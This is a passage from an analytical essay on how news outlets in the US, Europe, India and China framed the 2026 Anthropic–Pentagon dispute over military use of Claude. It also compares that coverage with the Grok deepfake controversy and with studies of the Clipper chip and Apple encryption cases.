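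Amodei started to say no, then shifted to the second kind of knowledge. He said companies in a free market can sell different products on different principles, and that Anthropic was "a good judge" of what its models could do reliably. This is a decent answer on autonomous weapons but a weaker one on surveillance, where the issue is what the law ought to allow and an AI company has no special authority. He seemed to recognize this, since he added that a private company and the Pentagon could not go on arguing over such questions and that Congress should settle them.

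Kent next pointed out that Boeing does not tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Hegseth had made the same comparison three days earlier, and AllSides had included it in its roundup, but Kent did not attribute it to him. The phrase is distinctive and the official used it first, so this is good evidence that a sponsor's argument passed into a journalist's question. Kent did attribute the opposite accusation, saying "Critics call this an abuse of power". Because she attributed only the criticism, it sounded like an opinion, while the Pentagon's argument sounded like common sense.

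The blog flyingpenguin went much further in *DisInfo 101*, which called Kent a government shill and said she asked no questions about the government's behavior. But the transcript shows that Kent asked whether the government had abused its power and pressed the point when Amodei avoided it. She also asked what announcing such decisions on social media suggested about officials' ability to handle national security. The blog's table of her questions omits these. The blog is right on a narrower point, that she never asked how Hegseth could justify the designation or what it might mean for other companies that negotiate with the government.

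Interviewers normally put the absent side's case to their guest, and when CBS interviewed Amodei, that case was that Anthropic had overreached. CBS had interviewed Michael the evening before. To judge the network fairly, one would need to know whether it pressed him as hard about state power as it pressed Amodei about corporate power.

Most people who heard about the interview probably did not read the transcript, and news articles framed it differently. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"* opened by saying that Amodei wanted to keep working with the military if it addressed Anthropic's concerns. Fortune (2026) opened with Trump's accusation that Anthropic had endangered troops and Amodei's reply that the company was patriotic. Neither opening repeated the question of who knows better.

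### Headlines on the August ruling

Coverage of the August ruling is easier to compare because every outlet was summarizing the same court order. Two headlines closely resemble Reuters' "US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting": Weinger's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), for Axios, and *U.S. Judge Blocks Trump Defense Department's Anthropic Blacklisting* (2026), on the technology blog Daring Fireball.

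Four other headlines quote Lin's finding that the government's measures were "illegal and baseless":

- Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), for the Associated Press
- Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), for Nextgov, which covers government technology
- Dent's *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), for Engadget
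- MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026), from a regulatory news service

The remaining four headlines have less in common. Fortune ran the Associated Press text under its own headline, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026). The conservative Washington Examiner used the name "War Department" in *Federal judge rules War Department's designation of Anthropic*, whose full headline ends with the word "illegal". The legal news service Law360 published *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The discussion site Slashdot reposted a report from The Guardian as *Pentagon's Blacklisting of Anthropic Was Unlawful, US Judge Rules* (2026).

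| Headline | Named first | Main verb | Name for the department | Calls the action illegal or unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Judge | Blocks | Pentagon | No |
| Weinger, Axios | Judge | Blocks | Pentagon | No |
| Daring Fireball | Judge | Blocks | Defense Department | No |
| Huamani, Associated Press | Judge | Says | Pentagon | Yes |
| Kelley, Nextgov | Judge | Rules | None | Yes |
| Dent, Engadget | Judge | Rules | Pentagon | Yes |
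| MLex | Administration | Rules | None | Yes |
| Associated Press text in Fortune | Judge | Punished (of the Pentagon) | Pentagon | Yes |
| Washington Examiner | Judge | Rules | War Department | Yes |
| Law360 | Judge | Rejects | None | No |
| Slashdot, from The Guardian | Pentagon | Rules | Pentagon | Yes |

Nine of the eleven headlines begin with the judge, and none begin with Anthropic. These headlines are not a random sample, and no second coder checked them, so the counts describe only this set. The Stochastic Parrot's *Judge rules Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting unlawful; headlines split on who did it* (2026), a larger automated comparison, similarly found that twelve of sixteen headlines began with the judge. One of the two models it used, a version of Anthropic's Claude, evaluated the results, and the site disclosed this conflict of interest. The comparison is mainly useful as a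 guide to other articles. For example, it quotes the Washington Post's headline, "AI firm Anthropic wins case challenging Pentagon blacklisting", which presents a legal finding as a victory and so is closer to the strategy frame.

A headline's wording affects how much readers learn about right and wrong. "Blocks" describes what happens next, and the Pentagon could still have had a good case. Seven headlines use "illegal" or "unlawful," which express a judgment, but all seven attribute that judgment to a court.

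Very few of these headlines contain the retaliation frame, even though retaliation was central to the ruling. Only Fortune's headline, in which a company is punished for "arrogance", comes close to linking the penalty with the company's disagreement. Hegseth had used that word to condemn Anthropic in his February post, and Lin quoted it as evidence of why the government had acted. A program that searched for "arrogance" would put the Fortune headline under the wrong frame.

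When a headline doesn't link the designation to criticism of the government, the text just below it often does. Engadget's summary line quotes Lin's statement that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Law360's headline uses the phrase "blank check" without mentioning critics, but its summary describes the designation as retaliation for public criticism. Someone who coded only headlines would therefore conclude that the press had mostly ignored retaliation, the opposite of what they would conclude from the opening paragraphs.

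The name an outlet uses for the Defense Department is a poor guide to its politics. Masnick argued in Techdirt that only Congress can rename the department and that anyone who writes "Department of War" is "clearly sucking up to the administration". But Lin used that name in a ruling against the administration, and MLex used it in its summary. Among conservative papers, the Examiner wrote "War Department" while the Washington Times wrote "Defense Department".

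The Washington Times also shows how much a paper's news coverage can differ from its opinion writing. In February its opinion writer attacked Anthropic's executives, but in August The Washington Times (2026) reported that the judge considered the ban "more a fit of rage than a well-founded policy", which is harsher than anything in the Reuters or Associated Press openings. All three outlets reported that Lin was a Biden appointee, but the conservative Washington Times did so in its second paragraph, Reuters in its fourth and the Associated Press in its seventh.

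### The same article under many names

Part of the uniformity in August came from wire agencies, which sell articles to other outlets. Reuters called the ruling "the latest turn in the Claude maker's high-stakes fight with the military" in its first sentence. An American radio station, 93.5 The Lloyd, published the same sentence in Queen's Reuters report. The Stochastic Parrot also found the sentence in the right-leaning New York Post, which changed only "U.S." to "US", and at NBC News, which adjusted the names of the judge and the department.

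The wording had already appeared in March, when Lin first blocked the blacklisting temporarily. The American Bazaar, in a story that credited Reuters, described that decision as the latest turn in the same high-stakes fight. "Latest turn" and "high-stakes fight" belong to the strategy frame, so twice in five months, one agency's stock sentence put that frame at the top of stories in outlets with quite different politics.

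Outlets that used the same text sometimes framed it differently. Daring Fireball quoted Reuters at length but added "Trump" to the headline and commented that the "imperial aspects" of his second term were falling apart. An Associated Press article by a single reporter appeared under its original headline in NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), while Fortune ran it under the "arrogance" headline, which gave it a different emphasis.

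Outlets can also produce similar coverage without sharing copy, because they quote the same documents. In March, the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* and an article in the left-leaning Daily Beast quoted the same three sentences from Lin's order in the same sequence. The Examiner called the decision "hardly surprising" given her skepticism at the hearing. The Daily Beast also quoted her phrase "Orwellian notion" and used "Orwellian" in the story's web address.

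Outlets also drew on a small pool of experts. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the threatened designation "deeply idiotic" in Bloomberg and later told Metz of the *New York Times* that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic was "flatly illegal". GW Law's *In the News* lists Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University as a source for Defense One and MIT Technology Review and as the writer of a Nextgov article on the dispute.

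A study of journalists' choices should count the Reuters article once, while a study of what the public saw should count every republished copy, preferably weighted by audience. The two methods could give very different totals for the strategy frame from the same articles.

### Criticism from the right and the left

George Landrith, president of the conservative Frontiers of Freedom Institute, made the fullest complaint that journalists believed Anthropic too readily. In *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, published in the Washington Examiner, he wrote that much of the coverage "cedes all credulity to Anthropic". Like Michael, he argued that the red lines added nothing to existing law and policy, and he concluded that the company was putting on a performance. He wrote that it had lost a contract but gained a "branding coup" as Claude's downloads soared.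 Landrith had taken a side in the dispute himself, leading a coalition letter that urged Hegseth to cancel the contract and treat Anthropic's behavior as a supply-chain risk.

His best argument was to ask whether people who applauded Anthropic would also applaud Elon Musk for setting political conditions on the use of Starlink, his satellite internet service, in Ukraine. A reporter who would call Musk's conditions interference and Anthropic's conditions principle needs to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that Anthropic stated its limits in its terms from the start, but that is a point about contracts and leaves open the larger question of unelected power.

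The evidence for his claim about coverage is thinner, because he quotes only one piece, an opinion article in the Washington Post. Several news reports from the same days were not credulous. On February 27, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) printed Michael's "God-complex" post and pointed out that the dispute could help Anthropic recruit idealistic engineers before an expected stock offering. Four days later, the newspaper's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reported experts' frustration that years of AI marketing had persuaded the government to use the technology for high-stakes tasks. That criticism applies to Anthropic as much as to anyone. Kent's questions to Amodei were not deferential either.

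The complaint still has some merit. Although the March 3 article was skeptical, its reporter referred to "Anthropic's moral stand" without attributing the phrase to anyone. Metz asked in the guide why the Pentagon had not simply stopped using Anthropic, and answered that this would have been "an easier solution", a view Amodei shared. Such sympathetic language appeared in news pages as well as opinion pages. These examples don't show how common it was, and the Examiner's own March headline put "supply chain risk" in skeptical quotation marks.

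Critics on the left complained that praise for the red lines distracted people from what Claude was already doing. The US-Israeli war against Iran began on February 28, the day after Trump's ban. The Washington Post soon reported that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, had used Claude to suggest hundreds of targets, give their coordinates and rank them. In Nonzero's *Iran and the immorality of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, Robert Wright argued that Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons would have made no difference, since a person presumably approved each list. In his view, the company could keep to both its red lines and still help kill civilians in a war he considered illegal.

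Wright inferred from the Post's description of Maven that it was "fairly likely" Claude had helped select an elementary school where an American strike killed more than 100 children. Reporters later found that the school was on the military's target list because somebody had mistaken it for a military site, but this does not establish what part Claude played. Wright's broader point about the red lines does not depend on Claude's role in the strike.

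Wright was criticizing the admiration for Amodei more than the news coverage, and the argument is only half right about the coverage. Journalists did report Claude's role in the war. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the military was still using Claude and that the model was "deeply embedded" in its systems. Before the war, Newsweek had asked how the military used AI on the battlefield, and the Washington Times had brought up the Maduro raid, though it treated Anthropic's part as something to be proud of.

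But outlets tended to cover the legal dispute and the military's existing use of Claude in separate articles. In the CBS interview, Amodei mentioned "combat support operations" in his first answer, and Kent never asked what they were. When she asked for a worst case, they discussed autonomous weapons that did not yet exist. Reuters' August article described a fight over "AI safety on the battlefield" but did not mention Iran, where Claude had already been used in war. A reader who followed only the legal dispute could have concluded that military use of Claude was mainly a future danger.

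Landrith and Wright want opposite policies, but both object that the story came to center on the red lines, which Anthropic chose and publicized. The articles support this objection better than the claim that reporters took Anthropic's side.

### Covering the Pentagon from outside the building

Reporters had less access to the Pentagon than to the AI developer in this dispute. In September 2025 the Pentagon issued a 17-page memo that barred accredited journalists from using even unclassified information unless an official had approved its release. It later revised the policy but still banned the "solicitation" of unreleased information. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Press Leaves the Pentagon* (2025) reports that nearly every major outlet, including Fox News, refused to sign the policy and lost its passes that October. Three American outlets signed: One America News, The Federalist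 and the Epoch Times, whose national security reporter resigned in protest. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the policy was a matter of national security and did not restrict journalism.

The rules could affect sourcing because reporters outside the building lose chance conversations, such as meeting a general on the way to lunch and asking about a rumor, and people inside become more afraid to talk. Konstantin Toropin, who co-wrote the Associated Press story on the eve of the deadline, described a "growing culture of fear" among service members in CJR's *Throwing Them Out* (2026). The article also reports planned random polygraph tests and, in June 2026, a decision to close the Pentagon press office to journalists. CJR, a trade publication for journalists, strongly opposes the restrictions, but these details are specific.

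Anthropic gave interviews, published long statements and supplied spokespeople. Much of the Pentagon's case came from social media. Metz, for example, took Michael's denial of active negotiations from a post. In August, Reuters and the Associated Press printed a statement from Anthropic. Reuters got no immediate reply from the Pentagon, and the Associated Press got none from the White House, so they took the government's side from court filings and hearings. NPR's copy includes the Justice Department's argument at a hearing that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the military to inspect like ordinary hardware.

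This may have hurt the Pentagon's case. An official who explains a worry about missile defense to a reporter sounds more reasonable than one who posts that a chief executive has a God complex. If the posts are all that reporters have, readers will see the arrogance frame mainly as an insult. Some of the imbalance that Landrith blamed on gullible journalists could have come from the department's press policy.

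The link is hard to prove, though. The restrictions took effect months before the dispute became public, so there is no earlier coverage of it to compare. Officials could have given more interviews under any press policy, and Michael did give one to CBS. Reporters also continued to use unnamed sources. Defense One cited them for a headline that called the Pentagon's legal reasoning "dubious", and the Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel for its report on the school strike. Tara Copp, one of the Post's reporters, said the team also went to Israeli officials because it knew the administration "wouldn't say anything". In that case, the restrictions seem to have changed who the sources were but not prevented the report.

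### Counts of the coverage

No scholar appears to have published a content analysis of this dispute as of early December 2026. The closest academic work, by Piper and Pearman, is about AI news in general, and the articles it covers end in September 2024, well before the dispute began.

*Narrative Risk in the AI Era* (Sengupta, 2026) reports results from Agility PR Solutions, a company that sells media monitoring to public relations departments and published the analysis on its own site. Agility classed 24 percent of coverage of Anthropic as positive, 66 percent as neutral and 10 percent as negative. It classed 7 percent of OpenAI's coverage as positive, 66 percent as neutral and 24 percent as negative.

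The OpenAI figures add up to 97 percent. Rounding cannot explain the missing three points, because rounding three shares to whole numbers changes their total by at most one point. Both companies have a neutral share of 66 percent, so someone may have copied that number where OpenAI's true figure was 69, but Agility gives no explanation. Agility also calls OpenAI's 24 percent negative share "double" Anthropic's 10 percent, when it is 2.4 times as large.

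The arithmetic matters more because readers cannot check the method. Sengupta does not give the number of articles, the outlets, the dates, or the rules for calling an article positive. It is also unclear whether people or software sorted the articles, and whether reprints of the same Reuters story were counted separately. Sengupta cites officials calling Amodei a "liar" as an example of negative sentiment toward Anthropic. But reporters do not endorse an insult by quoting it, and an article built around that quotation could leave readers thinking worse of the Pentagon.

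Agility also had a commercial reason to find a dramatic contrast, because it sells tools for tracking "narrative positioning", which its article concludes is growing in importance, as the episode shows. The claim that OpenAI got worse press than Anthropic in early March is plausible, given the backlash over OpenAI's contract and Altman's admission that the deal looked "sloppy", but Agility's percentages add little support for it.

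The analysis is most useful for its list of five themes: corporate control, safeguards, retaliation, market rivalry, and a contest between "woke" and "patriotic" AI. The first four roughly match frames a researcher would have chosen in advance. The last is the partisan theme, which fits the six frames poorly, so a future codebook for this dispute would need a category for it.

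## How coverage differs between countries

North American newspapers are more likely than Chinese, Indian or Middle Eastern ones to draw a warning from a story about AI. Piper and Pearman call this a cautionary bias. The term refers only to how common the warnings are, so they may still be justified. The North American sample consists of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*. The other eight outlets are three Indian newspapers, three Middle Eastern news organizations, *China Daily* and the *South China Morning Post*.

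Two language models extracted moral keywords from each article. The researchers gave them eight versions of the instructions so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrasing. An article counted as cautionary if it had at least one of 13 keywords, including "risk", "ethics", "privacy", "safety" and "security".

The regional gap of 15.1 percentage points, which fell to 5.0 after an adjustment for sentiment, is an average, and the difference varies from place to place. The study's regression coefficients imply that the odds of a cautionary moral were 54 percent lower in the Chinese outlets than in the North American ones, 48 percent lower in the Indian outlets and 36 percent lower in the Middle Eastern ones. After the adjustment, the odds were 35 percent lower in the Chinese outlets and 21 percent lower in the Indian ones, and the Middle Eastern difference nearly disappeared. Leaving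 out each newspaper in turn kept the adjusted gap between 3.9 and 6.3 points, so no single newspaper produced it.

The adjustment may remove too much, though. An article about a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice is both negative and cautionary because the AI did harm. Comparing equally negative articles therefore hides some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to measure. They tried to address this by showing that North American articles on other subjects were negative too. But those articles came from the same search for "AI", and both sentiment questions in the appendix ask how the story represents AI, which doesn't suit articles on other subjects.

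### Other counts, and their limits

Piper and Pearman cite a 2025 comparison of twelve countries by Ittefaq and colleagues, *Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence (AI)*, which also found North American news relatively negative. That study used topic modeling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together. Piper and Pearman object that such methods do not account for an article's narrative.

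In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found that the AI risks covered in the press differ by country. They sorted reported harms into the categories of an existing list of AI risks. Social, economic and environmental risks were the largest category overall, but they made up a much smaller share of coverage in Indian and Israeli outlets than in outlets in the United States, Britain, Australia and South Africa. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, and left-leaning ones about social and economic harm. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans toward free news sites.

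Bárbara Mota compared newspapers in the global North and South. Freie Universität Berlin's *Weapon, wonder or both* (2026) summarizes the work, reporting that the two groups told "fundamentally divergent narratives" and that the rivalry between China and the United States was a main theme. Two other studies suggest that averages by region can mislead. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* found that humanlike descriptions of AI varied more by outlet than by region. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found reporting in one American, one Dutch and one Brazilian newspaper more critical than scholars had assumed.

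The most positive figure comes from Carma, a company that sells media monitoring. It classed 57 percent of global AI coverage as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Carma also found that chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive, so some of the optimism it counted may come from the people quoted.

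| Study | Sample | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 articles on AI, 12 outlets, four regions | January 2022 to September 2024 |
| Allaham and colleagues | 31,252 articles, 115 websites, six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 |
| Mota, summarized by Freie Universität Berlin | 6,829 articles, 12 newspapers, global North and South | 2010 to 2024 |
| *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* | 18,032 articles, 15 outlets, four regions | 2022 to 2024 |
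| Study described by the University of Manchester | Three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil | June 2020 to September 2023 |
| Carma, reported by Middle East AI News | 12,000 articles, 500 outlets, 37 markets | 2025 |

All six samples end before the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic became public. They can show what tone and themes a country's readers were used to, but little about disputes between a company and a state, because none of their measures records whom an article blames. Under Piper and Pearman's keywords, for example, an editorial that backed Amodei because of privacy and one that backed Hegseth because of security would both count as cautionary.

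The averages are also poor predictors of individual stories. *China Daily* is in the group of outlets that were less inclined to warn about AI, yet it framed the Anthropic dispute as a warning throughout.

### Europe: where are the rules?

Much of the European news reporting began as agency copy. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle credited the Associated Press, AFP and Reuters for both Vaid's February report on the ultimatum, *Pentagon gives ultimatum to Anthropic over AI curbs* (2026), and Fatimah's (2026) report on the designation nine days later. German and American readers could therefore have read much the same account of the deadline, although Becerra and Paganoni (2026) observe in *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* that the emphasis of syndicated news often changes when it crosses borders.

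Deutsche Welle's first sentence favored Anthropic by saying that the Pentagon wanted the technology opened for "unrestricted" military use. The Pentagon's phrase was "all lawful purposes", and its argument was that the law supplies the restrictions. A reader who believes Amodei's point about gaps in surveillance law may find "unrestricted" close enough, but Deutsche Welle used the word before readers had heard that the two sides disagreed about whether the law was restrictive enough.

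European editorials were more distinctive. On March 12, The Irish Times (2026) treated the standoff as evidence that AI's governance was falling further behind its development. A Guardian editorial on AI in war called for democratic oversight and multilateral controls. Both mainly blamed the absence of rules, which none of the six frames describes well.

The two editorials also linked the dispute to the war in Iran. The *Irish Times* noted that AI was already helping to select bombing targets there. American outlets tended to cover the two subjects in separate articles. But editorials can cover more ground than news reports, so the type of article may explain this difference as much as the continent does.

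The Guardian also published the clearest argument against relying on either side. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders, argues that the Pentagon will maximize its fighting power within the law, that Anthropic will try to win customers' confidence, and that neither is acting in the public's interest. The essay argues that legislatures should restrict mass surveillance or autonomous weapons if people object to them, and strengthen the protections in procurement law if people object to the government coercing a company. Both writers are American, so their essay is not necessarily a British view even though it appeared in a British newspaper.

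Other European coverage reported more on motives. A March 5 *Le Monde* article, as summarized by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, reported Amodei's allegation that the administration favored competitors who had made large political donations. This allegation, which came from one party to the dispute, adds a charge of favoritism to the retaliation frame.

By September some coverage had turned to Europe's own position. In *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Constantin (2026), writing for the technology site The Next Web, reported on a speech by Michael and pointed out that the EU's AI Act excludes defense entirely. A European defense ministry could therefore make the Pentagon's demand without breaching the act, which complicates the view that the dispute was an American failure that European law had avoided.

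### India: an elected government or a private company?

Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, published the day after Lin's August ruling, asked whether an AI system's "conscience" in a war room should belong to the government that voters chose or to the firm that made the system. The question resembles the one Kent put to Amodei on CBS, but it is fairer because it includes the basis for each side's claim. The headline was less balanced. It used the strategy frame, declaring that Anthropic "took on the Pentagon and won", although the company's separate case in a Washington appeals court was still undecided.

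Ten days before the ruling, the Deccan Chronicle published *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026), an article from the Indian news agency PTI. The headline presented democracy as the potential victim. The article described Anthropic's insistence that a person stay in the "kill chain" (the sequence of decisions that leads to a lethal strike) as only a partial answer.

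Indian readers could also find the dispute in a story about how competently the US government was handling AI. *US AI arms race* (2026), which ChinaTechNews.com posted with a photograph and links from the *Hindustan Times*, described a government struggling to keep up with a technology it needed against China. Its main example was a mid-July letter in which the US Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by September 1. About a month later, the Pentagon changed course. The article drew on *New York Times* reporting, but its arms-race headline shifted attention from a confusing procurement order to the question of who would win.

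The most original Indian contribution was a think tank paper, the Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026). It argued that Anthropic had helped make the case against itself by telling governments for years that advanced AI was powerful enough to need controls like those on nuclear technology. The Pentagon could then reply that something so powerful should not be left to a private company. In framing terms, Anthropic had promoted a definition of the problem that the Pentagon could use to argue for a different remedy.

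The argument explains why Anthropic's safety warnings were useful to its opponents, but it proves less than it seems to. A government's power to regulate a dangerous technology does not entitle it to punish a supplier that disagrees with it. Hegseth also did not need the nuclear analogy, since his comparison with Boeing treats Claude as ordinary military equipment.

### China: principled in March, hostile in September

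*China Daily*, a state newspaper, published Yang's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (2026) on March 9. The article presented the standoff as proof of the dangers of "rapidly militarizing" AI and called Anthropic's stance "principled" in the newspaper's own voice. Yang quoted two experts, both from Chinese universities. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that models like Claude were not predictable or robust enough for lethal autonomous weapons, which was also Amodei's argument. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that punishing companies for their safeguards would teach the industry to put contracts first.

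Nobody in the article makes the Pentagon's case. Yang also leaves out Anthropic's restrictions on Chinese-controlled companies, and attributes the risk of an arms race to American policy without considering China's own military AI. The article's remedy is red lines agreed through the United Nations. A critic of the Pentagon could accept nearly every sentence, but the omissions make the article one-sided.

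In the weekly *Beijing Review*, Wang's *AI Crossroads* (2026) was blunter, saying that many saw the case as "technological ethics being overridden by political power". Han's *AI's Red Lines Tested in Anthropic's Showdown With the Pentagon* (2026), on China's City News Service, portrayed OpenAI as a rival "beating a path to the Pentagon".

Coverage of the August ruling was much plainer. *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, is a short report from the state news agency Xinhua with no commentary and no mention of China. Its headline was similar to the American ones. In the second paragraph, Xinhua said that the government had unlawfully retaliated after Anthropic refused two uses of Claude, stating the retaliation frame earlier and more directly than most American headlines did. Xinhua did not need to add criticism of the American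 government because the judge's ruling already contained it.

These outlets publish in English for foreigners, so they show what Chinese officials want outsiders to read. Commentary in Chinese was more mocking. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that irony was the dominant emotion on social media. In the same week as the ultimatum, Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities on an industrial scale, and now Washington had given Anthropic a label that people associated with Huawei. Several outlets answered the accusation with the phrase "the thief crying thief", because Anthropic had trained its own models on data from the internet.

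The commentators did not all agree. A column on the news site Guancha argued that Amodei was consistent, since he feared powerful AI in anyone's hands and drew red lines "in both directions". The business site TMTPost predicted that idealists like Anthropic would end up "under the wheels of power". According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers thought China had settled the matter long ago, because its companies never claimed a right to limit military use. This is the obedience frame with hardly any moral judgment, in which companies comply because states are stronger.

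*Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, a survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found Chinese commentators making the same point as the Takshashila researchers, that companies that sell themselves as vital to national security strengthen the state's claim to control them. The survey noted that Beijing benefits when American policy looks chaotic, but acknowledged that the contradiction was real. Chinese writers also turned a familiar American accusation back on the US, asking why anyone should trust American AI if the government can compel access to it.

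ChinaTalk found a different argument in Taiwan, where Pei-Shiue Hsieh, of a defense research institute, warned that ethical limits bind only democracies and could leave China with an overwhelming lead in autonomous weapons. Hsieh used the national-security frame much as the Pentagon did, but for readers who live much closer to China.

China's state press lost its sympathy for Anthropic after Amodei published an essay on September 12 that called for slower AI development and for measures to hold back China's progress. The Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China and quoted an expert who called the rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026) reported that a *Global Times* editorial had described the essay as a "Cold War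 playbook". *Global Times* and *China Daily* are different newspapers, but both answer to the Chinese state. Anthropic already held hawkish views on China in March, but *China Daily* ignored them then. This fits Archetti's conclusion that national interest explains much of the coverage outside the United States.

Commercial outlets focused more on the business consequences. In the financial site Wallstreetcn, Yang Chen (2026) covered the same September speech by Michael as The Next Web did. The article relayed his case at length, including his complaint that Anthropic had picked a friendly court in liberal northern California and his demand for software that the military could use for all lawful purposes. Investors wanted to know whether Anthropic would get its military business back, so Michael's position mattered more to them than whether it was justified.

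### Grok: when governments wanted more safeguards

The positions were reversed in a dispute over xAI's chatbot Grok, with governments objecting to what the developer allowed. Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X used Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them revealing or sexualized without the subjects' consent. On January 9 X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia did so a day later. On January 12 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and on January 26 the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. X meanwhile said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. Malaysia and Indonesia later restored access.

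Officials spoke about victims. Indonesia's communications minister described sexual deepfakes made without consent as a violation of human rights and dignity. The British prime minister's office said that turning the feature into a paid service insulted victims of sexual violence. Musk used the civil-liberties frame, with the state as the threat, when he answered that the British government was looking for an excuse for censorship. None of the six frames used for the Anthropic dispute covers the officials' concern, which is harm that a company's own product does to private people. A codebook meant for both disputes would need to add that frame.

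Comparing what each newspaper wrote about both disputes would show whether outlets that defended Anthropic's right to refuse a government also defended xAI's. The Anthropic coverage gives a partial answer, because few of the foreign outlets defended such a right. The *Irish Times* worried about weak governance, the *Guardian* wanted democratic oversight, and *China Daily* wanted international red lines. A newspaper with those views can support Ofcom in the xAI dispute without contradicting itself, as can anyone who accepts Schneier and Sanders's argument that the law should set the limits.

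The question is harder for people who admired Anthropic on the principle that a company may decide what its product will and will not do, because that principle also entitled xAI to choose looser rules. They can reply that the Pentagon was a customer that could buy from someone else, whereas the women in the photographs had never agreed to anything. Britain also had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, while no court had found that Anthropic was obliged to supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. But they then concede that their case for Anthropic never rested only on a company's freedom to set its own rules.

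Lin's ruling does not help Musk much, because she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while Ofcom was investigating what a product did.

Musk called Britain's action against his own company censorship, but weeks later he sided with the US government against a competitor. Hegseth announced the military's adoption of Grok in the same month that four regulators acted against it, and he complained about AI with too many restrictions.

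## Studies of coverage of the encryption disputes

The nearest American precedents for the dispute over Claude are two arguments about exceptional access to encrypted communications. Researchers have had years to study both, but they know more about what officials and companies argued than about what newspapers printed.

The first dispute began in 1992, when AT&T started developing a phone that would encrypt ordinary customers' conversations. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing a source of intelligence and hurried to set a standard with its own technology, the Clipper chip. As Schulze explains, government databases would hold a copy of each chip's key so that agents with a warrant could listen to calls. The White House announced the scheme in April 1993 and described it as voluntary. Nearly all technology companies and experts opposed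 it. Manufacturers sold only 10,000 to 15,000 Clipper phones, mostly to the government, and officials quietly dropped the proposal in the mid-1990s.

The second dispute followed a December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, that killed 14 people. The FBI had an attacker's iPhone but could not get past the passcode. On February 16, 2016, a magistrate ordered Apple to help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that applies only where no other law governs. The order required Apple to write software that would switch off some of the phone's security features so that the FBI could try one passcode after another. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, contested the order. In March the FBI found someone else who could open the phone, and the Justice Department told the court that it no longer needed Apple's help.

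### What Schulze counted

Schulze collected 22 documents about Clipper and 42 about Apple by snowball sampling, starting with a few documents and following their references to others. He sorted the speakers into supporters of exceptional access, opponents, and people looking for a compromise. He then coded their arguments and counted how often each occurred. He drew most of his coding categories from the documents themselves and a few, such as threats and extraordinary measures, from securitization theory.

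| Argument or phrase | Side | Dispute | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should have access with a court order or warrant | For access | Both | 39 |
| Terrorists use encryption | For access | Both | 31 |
| Criminals use encryption | For access | Both | 27 |
| Encryption obstructs law enforcement | For access | Both | 27 |
| "Backdoor" | Against | Both | 25 |
| Privacy and civil liberties need protection | Against | Both | 24 |
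| The means of access could fall into the wrong hands | Against | Both | 21 |
| "Government overreach" | Against | Both | 20 |
| Clipper is better than other products | For access | Clipper | 22 |
| Regulation would damage American business | Against | Clipper | 21 |
| Regulation would damage American business | Against | Apple | 1 |
| The case could affect every phone | Against | Apple | 40 |
| An order would set a dangerous legal precedent | Against | Apple | 26 |

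The government's case hardly changed in the 23 years between the Clipper and Apple disputes. Officials argued that encryption would keep investigators from doing their work, that criminals and terrorists would exploit it, and that a court order should therefore be enough to open any communication. The NSA had given a similar warning in 1979. The criminals whom officials mentioned most did change somewhat, from drug traffickers in the Clipper dispute to terrorists and child molesters in the Apple dispute. In both disputes, officials also acknowledged that encryption protects privacy and business secrets, and they asked for a balance between privacy and security.

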